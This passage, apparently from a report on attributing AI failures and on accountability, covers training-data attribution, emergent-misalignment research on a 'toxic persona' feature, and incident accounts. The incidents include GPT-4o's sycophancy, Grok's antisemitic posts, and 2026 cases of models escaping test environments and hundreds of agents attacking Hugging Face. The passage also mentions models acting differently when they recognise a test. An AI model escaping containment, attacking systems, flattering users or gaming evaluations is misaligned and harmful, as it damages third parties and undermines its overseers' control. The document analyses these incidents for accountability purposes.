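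Cost is the other obstacle. G has an entry for every pair of weights, which for a model with 7 billion weights comes to about 49 quintillion. A method called K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its block of G with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means storing about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. EK-FAC corrects part of the error this introduces, and ASTRA refines the EK-FAC result in repeated steps. TRAK instead compresses the gradients at random and averages over a few trained models. TracIn drops the curvature altogether and uses saved copies of the model from different points in training:

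score = Σ (learning rate × gradient on the output · gradient on the training example)

The score is positive when learning from the example also reduced the model's error on the output in question.

These methods can find training examples that a text search can't. Barez and colleagues show the examples that influenced a model's Chinese translation of a few sentences about playing frisbee with a dog. One was a clumsy text about a pop star's career, which doesn't mention frisbees or dogs but does pair English sentences with Chinese ones. OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of words of training text for passages whose wording matches an output, would be unlikely to pick it out.

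A high score is best treated as a lead and checked by retraining a smaller model without the suspect data. Even then, removing data can have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite work in which deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise other people's. They also describe a student model that picked up a hidden bias from a teacher model's number sequences, which would not have looked suspicious to a human reader.

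### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Sometimes researchers know which training data caused the harm but not why its effects were so broad. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on code with security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the model for the cause of harmful outputs. They trained versions of GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each, and trained others on correct answers for comparison. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The versions trained on correct answers didn't behave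 like this.

The search then went in three steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training and used a sparse autoencoder to measure which features had become more active. It had 2.1 million features, and they kept the 1,000 with the largest average increase.
2. They steered the model with each of these features, looking for ones that caused misbehaviour in the original GPT-4o when added and reduced it in the misaligned versions when subtracted. They limited the strength of the edits so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
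3. They read the texts that activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

The strongest feature was most active on the words of morally dubious characters and on prompts asking a model to play a persona without rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training data. Such a character would give bad car advice, so training on bad car advice strengthens the character, including its other habits.

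The model trained on insecure code was easy to repair. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers to the test prompts were still misaligned, and those came from one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so some of the original behaviour remained. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal levels after 180 steps.

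This is one of the best examples of an internal diagnosis with a causal test, but the repair, retraining on good data, didn't use the feature. A developer could have tried it after just reading the bad answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona", so part of the explanation was also visible in the model's written reasoning.

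The feature seems more useful as an early warning. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the behavioural tests found no misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. Wang and colleagues had found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, which an auditor usually can't do. When they looked for features without using the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 most active on the training data, though they didn't repeat the steering step that way. They also point out that their case was fairly easy, because the fault was obvious and they had only a short period of extra training to examine.

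Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. They compared features chosen for their suspicious labels with 50 per model picked at random from those that had shifted most in training. In the three models for which they give averages, the random features caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers and the chosen ones in 2% to 5%. The labels therefore helped identify features that cause misalignment. But only a fifth of the chosen features caused any, and features that shifted more during training weren't more likely to do so.

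The results of subtracting features complicate the diagnosis. In Gemma 2, one of the four models, subtracting a single feature cut misalignment to about 1%. But a different feature caused the most misbehaviour when added, and subtracting that one didn't reliably fix the misaligned versions. Subtracting the strongest feature in Qwen2.5, another of the models, didn't reliably fix its misaligned versions either. An investigator therefore needs to test a suspected feature by both adding and subtracting it.

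Vetter and colleagues then tried to trace the features back to data. They ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated the features and found stories of villains, domination and "harmful agency" at the top. Training a model on those pages didn't reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Strongly activating the features was therefore not enough for a page to cause the fault. The pages also came from a public stand-in collection, because the developers hadn't disclosed the real training data.

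Features found in a model that is already misaligned might reflect the misalignment without having caused it. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any harmful training and tests them against random directions of matching size.

### Incidents explained by records and retesting

Public explanations of the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 came mainly from records of what people had changed and from rerunning the system under different conditions.

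OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

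The evidence was a list of the changes, pre-release test results, a small user trial and two days of monitoring after release. The tests had looked good and the users in the trial had liked the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Going back to the older version shows fairly well that the fault came from the update, but not which change was responsible or whether it took several. Separating the effects of even three changes would mean training and comparing eight versions, one for every combination, and OpenAI didn't report doing that. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

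xAI did describe something closer to an experiment. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post. According to the statement in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours and left Grok susceptible to extremist views in existing posts. To find the exact wording responsible, xAI said, it ran "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it took parts of the instructions out and checked what changed. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, reproduces the three lines it identified. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

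This is a plausible counterfactual explanation at the level of the system prompt, though xAI gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. The ablations can show that this model behaved badly with the lines and better without them, but they don't establish xAI's further claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". A different model given the same lines might not have praised Hitler. To support its claim, xAI would have had to test the instructions on other models.

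A few days later Grok 4 produced a related fault with a different cause. According to xAI, quoted by Willison, Grok had no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the web and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". The immediate cause was a search result that existed because of the earlier incident. xAI changed the prompt because it could not remove the meme from the internet.

The 2026 incidents left far more material. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and in August OpenAI published a technical report. OpenAI retested the models under other settings, and CyberScoop quotes its finding that their tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is good evidence that the settings mattered a great deal, but the system prompt and software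 changed together, so the figure doesn't separate their effects. A 100-fold reduction can also still leave a serious risk if the original rate was high.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also traced causes further back and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. In late May, staff had noticed models reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the people on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Evidence of that decision was in the company's records and its employees' memories, so no probe or autoencoder could have recovered it.

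After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found incidents at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one case from January came to light only in August. Like a test, a search of records can miss a problem if nobody looks in the right place.

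The misunderstanding explains why the connection was open but not why the models then broke into real systems. Part of the answer is in the records, which show that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation. To test whether Claude relied on that statement, an investigator could vary the prompt or use the methods for detecting evaluation awareness. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. METR will see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

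The developers had a large advantage in all these cases because they knew what they had changed or could reverse the change and run the system again. An outsider with the model's weights but no records could have done little of this. Evidence from inside the model was more useful in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the data responsible was already known and the open question was why training on bad car advice led the model to suggest bank robbery. The public accounts also came from companies with an interest in which level of the system was blamed, since a fault in "deprecated code" is less embarrassing than a fault in the model.

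### Which agent, and at which step

Finding the cause gets harder when several AI agents work on a task together. Researchers have turned this into a benchmark problem called failure attribution, in which a method must identify the agent and the step that caused a failure from the record of the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a step as the cause if the run succeeds when the agent's action at that step is corrected and the run continues from there.

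More than one step can pass this test. When four agents prepare a price list, the search agent might copy an old price at step 3, the writing agent might put it in the list at step 7, and the checking agent might approve it at step 9. Correcting either the search or the check would have saved the run. *DCFA* (2026) follows the usual convention of calling the earliest such mistake the decisive error. That mistake is a sensible place to start repairs, but the convention assigns no fault to the checking agent. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure. Neither definition determines which person or company should answer for the failure.

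Rerunning the system isn't a reliable test either, because agents behave differently each time. Suppose the four agents produce a correct list in 30% of reruns from step 3 with nothing corrected, and in 80% with the price corrected. The correction then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, but a single successful rerun would reveal almost nothing about that effect.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses two scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method picks exactly the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it picks belongs to the right agent, even if that agent made its mistake at another step. In a team of four agents, random guessing would get the agent right about a quarter of the time.

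When Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025, their best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step. Later that year, West and colleagues prompted a model to reason about what would have happened if each step had gone differently. They reported step accuracy of about 47% on runs from automatically assembled teams and 29% on runs from teams designed by people. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better step accuracy than methods that ask a language model to read the record, while taking 79% less time than the fastest of them. The method computes an error score for each step from the pattern of the run, without generating text.

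These figures warrant some caution because the benchmark described in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) has only 184 failed runs from two agent systems, all using GPT-4o, now an old model. With so few runs, a score around 14% has a margin of error of about five points either way. *DCFA* also reports that existing methods do worse on long records, and the records that matter most tend to be long.

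The Hugging Face incident was much larger. METR's review, reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), put the number of agents that attacked the company at roughly 700 over six days. Early accounts had described one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. An investigator could look for the earliest mistake in that record, but correcting one agent's step might have changed nothing if another agent was about to post the same idea.

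## What accountability needs from an explanation

When a group of AI agents causes harm, the agents can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so somebody has to connect the failure to a person or company and judge what they did. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

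Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only providing information. The consequence can be a fine or ruinous publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose it. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. A developer that publishes a long technical report is being transparent, but it is accountable for the contents only if a particular body can question it about them.

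### Causation, blame and liability

People often use "accountable" to mean that someone caused a harm, deserves blame for it or has to pay for it. These are separate matters, and each needs different evidence. Take the invented pharmacy assistant that told a customer she could safely double her dose of painkillers:

| Concept | Question | Evidence about the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Did its action make a difference to the harm? | Reruns with and without its instruction to be reassuring |
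| Blame | What did it know, or what should it have known? | Warnings from the developer, complaints from earlier customers |
| Legal liability | Does the law require it to pay, or punish it? | Whatever facts the relevant law makes decisive |
| Accountability | Must it answer to a body that can judge it, with possible consequences? | The powers of the regulator or court |

A company can be liable without explaining anything. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that under US product liability law, someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anybody asking how the manufacturer made the design decision. A company can also give a forum a full account of a harm it caused and persuade the forum that it did nothing wrong.

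Finding the cause is only part of accountability. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a 2015 description by Olsen that includes "establishing facts and assigning causality" along with setting standards of conduct and building the capacity to punish breaches.

### The model's reasons and its makers' reasons

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a case in which explaining the algorithm would have answered the wrong question. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

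A faithful explanation of one post's ranking on Facebook might be that the post had drawn many angry reactions. Someone judging the company would want to know why its staff chose the weight for those reactions, when they learned what it did, and how they responded. Cen and Alur note that an auditor can't learn the developers' reasoning from the trained model alone, and that intent matters to culpability in much of US law.

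Some researchers look for something like intent in the AI system itself. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), proposes measures of whether an autonomous agent behaved as though it was pursuing the outcome that occurred. The thesis sets aside the debate about whether machines have consciousness or free will. Such measures could help distinguish an accident from the pursuit of a badly chosen goal, but the developer may have tried hard to prevent the agent from pursuing that goal.

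The Hugging Face incident raises both kinds of question. The pursuit of a higher score is a reason for the model's behavior. The staff who let the evaluation continue after an alert had their own reasons, which a forum would have to get from them and the company's records.

### Degree of responsibility

Several parties usually contribute to a harm, and Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to grade their causal contributions. If an action was a cause of the outcome, then

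degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. An action that wasn't a cause gets 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So N = 5, and each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the vote was 6–5 to begin with, nothing else has to change and N = 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) assigns each of the six winning voters in that case responsibility 1 and each of the five losing voters 0. The six degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a fixed total and can't be used directly to divide a bill for damages.

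In the pharmacy case, suppose that three things came before the dangerous answer. The developer had trained the model to agree too readily, the pharmacy had told it to be reassuring, and the customer had written that her doctor approved a higher dose. The degrees depend on how these combined:

| What the dangerous answer required | Developer | Pharmacy | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
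| Any one of the three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The training, plus either the instruction or the customer's remark | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, better training alone would have prevented the answer, so the developer gets 1. Deleting the pharmacy's instruction would have prevented it only if the customer's remark had been removed too. The pharmacy gets 1/2 because this one other change is needed.

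An explanation is useful here because investigators have to find out which row is true, and rerunning the assistant with different combinations of causes is a good way to do it. The calculation assumes that the causes guarantee the answer, but with a real language model, investigators would have to work with probabilities.

The result also depends on which causes the investigators list. Halpern gives the example that nobody could conclude that smoking caused lung cancer from a model with no variable for smoking. Similarly, if the investigators in the pharmacy case leave out the developer's decision not to test advice about doses, they can't assign that decision any responsibility. Halpern considers it an advantage that people then have to argue openly about which model describes the world better, but this is an advantage only if everyone with something at stake can take part.

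The degrees of responsibility don't account for duty or foresight. In the last row, the pharmacy and the customer both get 1/2, although a pharmacy has professional duties towards its customers and the customer may have misunderstood her doctor. The developer gets 1 whether it had ignored the fault for months or could not have found it. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definition leaves out intentions and each party's alternatives, and that moral judgements need both.

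They handle foresight through a separate quantity, the degree of blame:

blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

The probabilities used to calculate blame are those the party held when it acted, or those it should have held. For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle contains live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but none of them knew which rifle was live, so each has blame 1/10.

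Suppose the pharmacy's assistant works as the last row of the table describes. When the pharmacy wrote its instruction, it thought there was a 10% chance that the model agreed too readily, and it expected half of the customers who asked about doses to mention a doctor's approval.

| Situation | Probability | Pharmacy's responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, no remark | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
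| Faulty model, remark | 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.025 |
| Sound model | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Its blame is 0.075. If the developer had warned it that the model definitely had the fault, the probabilities in the first two rows would rise to 0.5 each and the blame to 0.75. The model, the conversation and the harm are the same in both versions, so the tenfold difference comes from the warning. An investigator would look for such a warning in the correspondence between the two companies.

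### The argument from explanation to accountability

Cano Córdoba claims that when an AI system causes harm, it must be possible to trace the system's reasoning in order to assign responsibility. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes the weaker claim that explanations are useful for this, citing Gryz and Rojszczak (2021), McDermid and colleagues (2021), and Ploug and Holm (2022) on patients' right to contest an AI diagnosis.

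A patient's complaint suits the argument well. The patient knows which decision they object to, a doctor or hospital owes them a duty of care, and there is usually somewhere to complain. Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The explanation is faithful to what determined the output.
2. It bears on a duty that some person or organisation had.
3. The forum can check it.
4. Consequences can follow from the forum's judgement.
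5. Therefore the explanation helps the forum hold that person or organisation to account.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think the law needs only fairly modest faithfulness from an explanation. It should identify the main factors in a decision, establish whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or explain why similar cases had different results. A court doesn't need to follow every step inside a model, just as it can judge a person's reasons without knowing about the signals between their neurons. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, for example, someone could resubmit the application with only the race changed.

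That test works if race is an input. If the model instead picks up race from a postcode or shopping habits, there is no single input to change. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore conclude that developers need to collect sensitive information, under strict limits, to check whether a model is reconstructing it.

Many technically good explanations are irrelevant to accountability because they don't help show whether anyone breached a duty. A lender has a duty not to discriminate by race, so evidence that race changed the decision matters. But if the developer of the pharmacy's assistant had a duty to test its advice about doses before release, no explanation of the assistant's answer will show whether the developer tested it.

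Checking an explanation requires the original input, the settings and the exact version of the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that AI systems don't keep these automatically. A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis months later, though the reasons may be inaccurate, but an AI developer has to plan in advance to keep the necessary records. When records are missing, courts can already draw conclusions against the party that should have supplied the information, or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping. Neither helps if nobody recorded the relevant fact. For instance, if a lender has never collected its applicants' ages, investigators can't identify which of its data stand in for age.

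Better explanation methods can't give the forum the powers that the last premise requires. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that people generally demand an explanation only when a decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, there is reason to suspect an error, and somebody could act on the answer.

The argument is sound if it claims only that explanations can help, but Cano Córdoba's stronger claim does not hold, at least as a general rule, because strict liability lets a court decide who pays without tracing anyone's reasoning.

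### True explanations chosen to protect someone

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) argues that current explanations may create "an illusion of accountability". In one of its examples, a self-driving car has an accident and its manufacturer releases explanations that point to poor road conditions or human error but leave out that the car braked late.

The explanations in this example can be correct. If either a better road or better brakes would have prevented the accident, then the road and the brakes each have responsibility 1. The explanation about the road would pass a faithfulness test because it is true of what happened. Martens and colleagues describe a similar case in which a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, more time in her job and a smaller loan request. The bank withholds the equally correct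 explanation that she would have got it if she were a man.

A forum with real powers can ask a car manufacturer whether the car would have stopped with normal brakes, or ask a bank to resubmit an application with the applicant's sex changed. The danger of being misled is greatest when the company chooses the question as well as the answer, as it does in a press release. To check an explanation, the forum therefore needs the right to ask for other explanations and the access to test them.

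Martens and colleagues use hypothetical examples and don't estimate how often companies select explanations in this way, so their paper is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is. They still consider explanations vital, and they support legal proposals that would require developers to tell regulators about the risks of their explanation methods in advance, instead of leaving users to discover those risks.

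### Statistics and guarantees

Another objection is that a forum may learn more from test results or mathematical proofs than from explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare all three. Statistics can show that a lender approves more men than women with otherwise similar applications, a pattern that no single decision would reveal. A proof can guarantee that an encryption scheme or a vote-counting procedure has certain properties, so nobody needs an explanation of each result. Explanations also cost money, which is a greater burden for small companies, and requiring them may lead a developer to reject a more accurate system because people can't follow it.

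Proofs need a precise statement of what the system should do, and nobody has one for "give customers safe and helpful advice". Statistics, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, can't establish blame or innocence in a particular decision. A lender that discriminates in general might still have had a good reason to refuse one applicant.

That limit is less strict for an AI system than for a human official, because investigators can rerun the same case many times. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives the dangerous answer to this customer's exact question in 20% of runs with the pharmacy's instruction and in 1% without it. If the instruction never prevents a dangerous answer that would otherwise have occurred, then

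share of dangerous answers due to the instruction = (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.20 = 95%

It is therefore 95% likely that this customer would have got a safe answer without the instruction. A court that decides civil cases on the balance of probabilities might well accept that as proof of causation. This evidence is behavioural and statistical, but it also explains a particular output, so a forum doesn't always have to choose between explanation and testing. The court would still need other evidence about what the pharmacy knew.

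### When the party under scrutiny explains itself

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor gives the account, so a forum normally starts with an interested party's version of events. With AI systems, the forum often has trouble getting beyond that version because the developer also controls the model and the logs and employs the staff who understand them. A company can deliberately give a misleading explanation, but perhaps more often it stops investigating once it finds a cause it considers acceptable.

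Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that organisational biases and commercial priorities constrain internal reviews, and that outsiders bring different methods as well as credibility. The Hugging Face incident partly supports their argument, since METR's outside review found that far more agents were involved than early accounts described.

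Outside evaluators can also depend on the company. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and the requirement doesn't prove that OpenAI changed anything important. But readers can't compare the published text with what METR would have written without these restrictions.

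One partial remedy is to have someone other than the developer produce the explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose separating the explanation system from the AI system it explains. Another company could then build the explanation system, and a regulator could measure how often its explanations correctly predict how the model responds to small changes in its input. This would guard against false explanations better than against selective ones.

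### How much access an outsider needs

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to send a model inputs of their choice and see the outputs. Access to training data or procedures can't replace this, since developers can build quite different models from the same data or with the same procedure. Queries test the actual model the company will release. They also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them when the developer changes the model's design.

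Their argument is sound as a case for a minimum. They don't claim that queries are always enough, and they say that such audits can't reveal developers' intentions or whether developers followed good practice. But later findings contradict their supporting claim that results from querying an AI system are guaranteed to be faithful to how it would behave in practice. Evaluators have since found models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

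Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a statistical test in which the starting assumption plays the part of a legal presumption. The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. Suppose a regulator requires that fewer than 1% of answers about doses be dangerous, and an auditor asks 100 independent questions and finds no dangerous answer. If the regulator presumes that the assistant complies, it passes. If the developer has to prove compliance, the same evidence is too weak, because an assistant that gave dangerous answers 1% of the time would still produce 100 safe ones in a row with probability

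0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The developer would need 299 safe answers in a row to bring this below 5%. Shifting the burden of proof this way remedies the problem of explainers having a stake in the outcome. It requires no access to the model's internals, but someone has to pay for the extra tests.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out how much further access might go. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and they propose these levels:

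| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. Outside evaluators have had from zero to more than 20 working days before a release, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access also has risks. An evaluator with grey-box access could work out details of a model's architecture, and one who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and legal agreements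 can probably manage these risks.

The levels are meant for finding dangerous capabilities, mostly before release, so they only partly fit assigning responsibility after a harm. Even AL3 centres on the model and technical information about it, and doesn't entitle an evaluator to question the staff who approved the release. But a related recommendation, that evaluators keep access to a model after a newer version replaces it, would be directly useful after an incident. Without that access, nobody outside the company could rerun the model that caused the harm.

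### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 some developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic described the idea that September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators would follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy its models, and could speak directly to employees. A forum needs this kind of access to learn why developers made their decisions, as well as why the model behaved as it did.

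In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the six evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

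OpenAI had already argued for outside assessment in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), on the grounds that it can confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. In November 2026 it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialise in tools for understanding models. The terms differ from those of METR's evaluation in June:

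| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model through an interface, its raw chains of thought, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

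Evaluators gain when a company loses its veto, since it can no longer suppress an unwelcome conclusion outright. But redactions could still remove the evidence that makes a conclusion convincing. METR addressed this in an earlier exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the missing material matters without learning what it is, but they have to trust the evaluator.

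Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers that trust misplaced. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. As evidence of ties between the two organisations, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

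Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's access. The lack of a veto addresses part of the complaint, but not the point about authority. Bovens allows for organisations to accept accountability voluntarily, and for forums that expose problems but leave the consequences to others, so METR's role could qualify while it lasts. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. If a developer can end an evaluator's access, the developer's obligation to explain itself is weakest after the most damaging findings.

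Funding is also a problem. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In October, it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Much of the money for checking the industry would then come from a company under scrutiny and from a firm that earns money when businesses adopt AI.

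Even a fully independent evaluator with good access depends on others to act on the findings. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits produce information which forums must understand and use, and that weak methods make the findings easier for a company to dispute. Diakopoulos adds that auditors may need access to several organisations, because many companies build products on other companies' models. An evaluator inside the developer of the pharmacy's assistant could find out why the model agreed so readily with customers, but would need the pharmacy's cooperation to learn why the pharmacy had told the assistant to be reassuring.

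## Legal rights to explanations and evidence

Evaluators inside AI companies get the access those companies agree to give. A rejected loan applicant, an injured customer or a regulator may have a legal right to more, but what they can demand depends on the purpose of the law that grants that right.

| What the law requires | Who receives it | Methods that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a decision about a person | That person | Counterfactual explanations or feature attribution, checked by rerunning the case |
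| Information about how a system works | A regulator, or a business that uses the system | Documentation, test results, attributions averaged over many cases |
| Evidence for a claim of damage | A court and the injured person | Logs, internal documents and reruns, perhaps with expert analysis of the model |

Even if a developer documents its system fully, a rejected applicant may not know why she was turned down. None of the rules in this section requires anyone to use a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

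### A phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

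An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already met its duty. CK challenged that decision in court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula over the surrounding year so that she could check all this.

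The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The agency also had to explain why the score it had shown her differed from the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.

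The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, but a short explanation in plain language gives CK little to check it against. The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this problem. A company that claims secrecy must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. If a company claims no secret and gives a tidy but false explanation, someone still has to suspect it and ask the authority to investigate.

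The Court of Justice's ruling seems to go further than some national courts had. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required companies to disclose only how much weight each factor carries across all cases. For example, income might carry half the weight overall, yet a poor credit history might decide one application. Since the Court of Justice said the explanation must also cover the result of the individual decision, disclosing only the overall weights would now be hard to defend.

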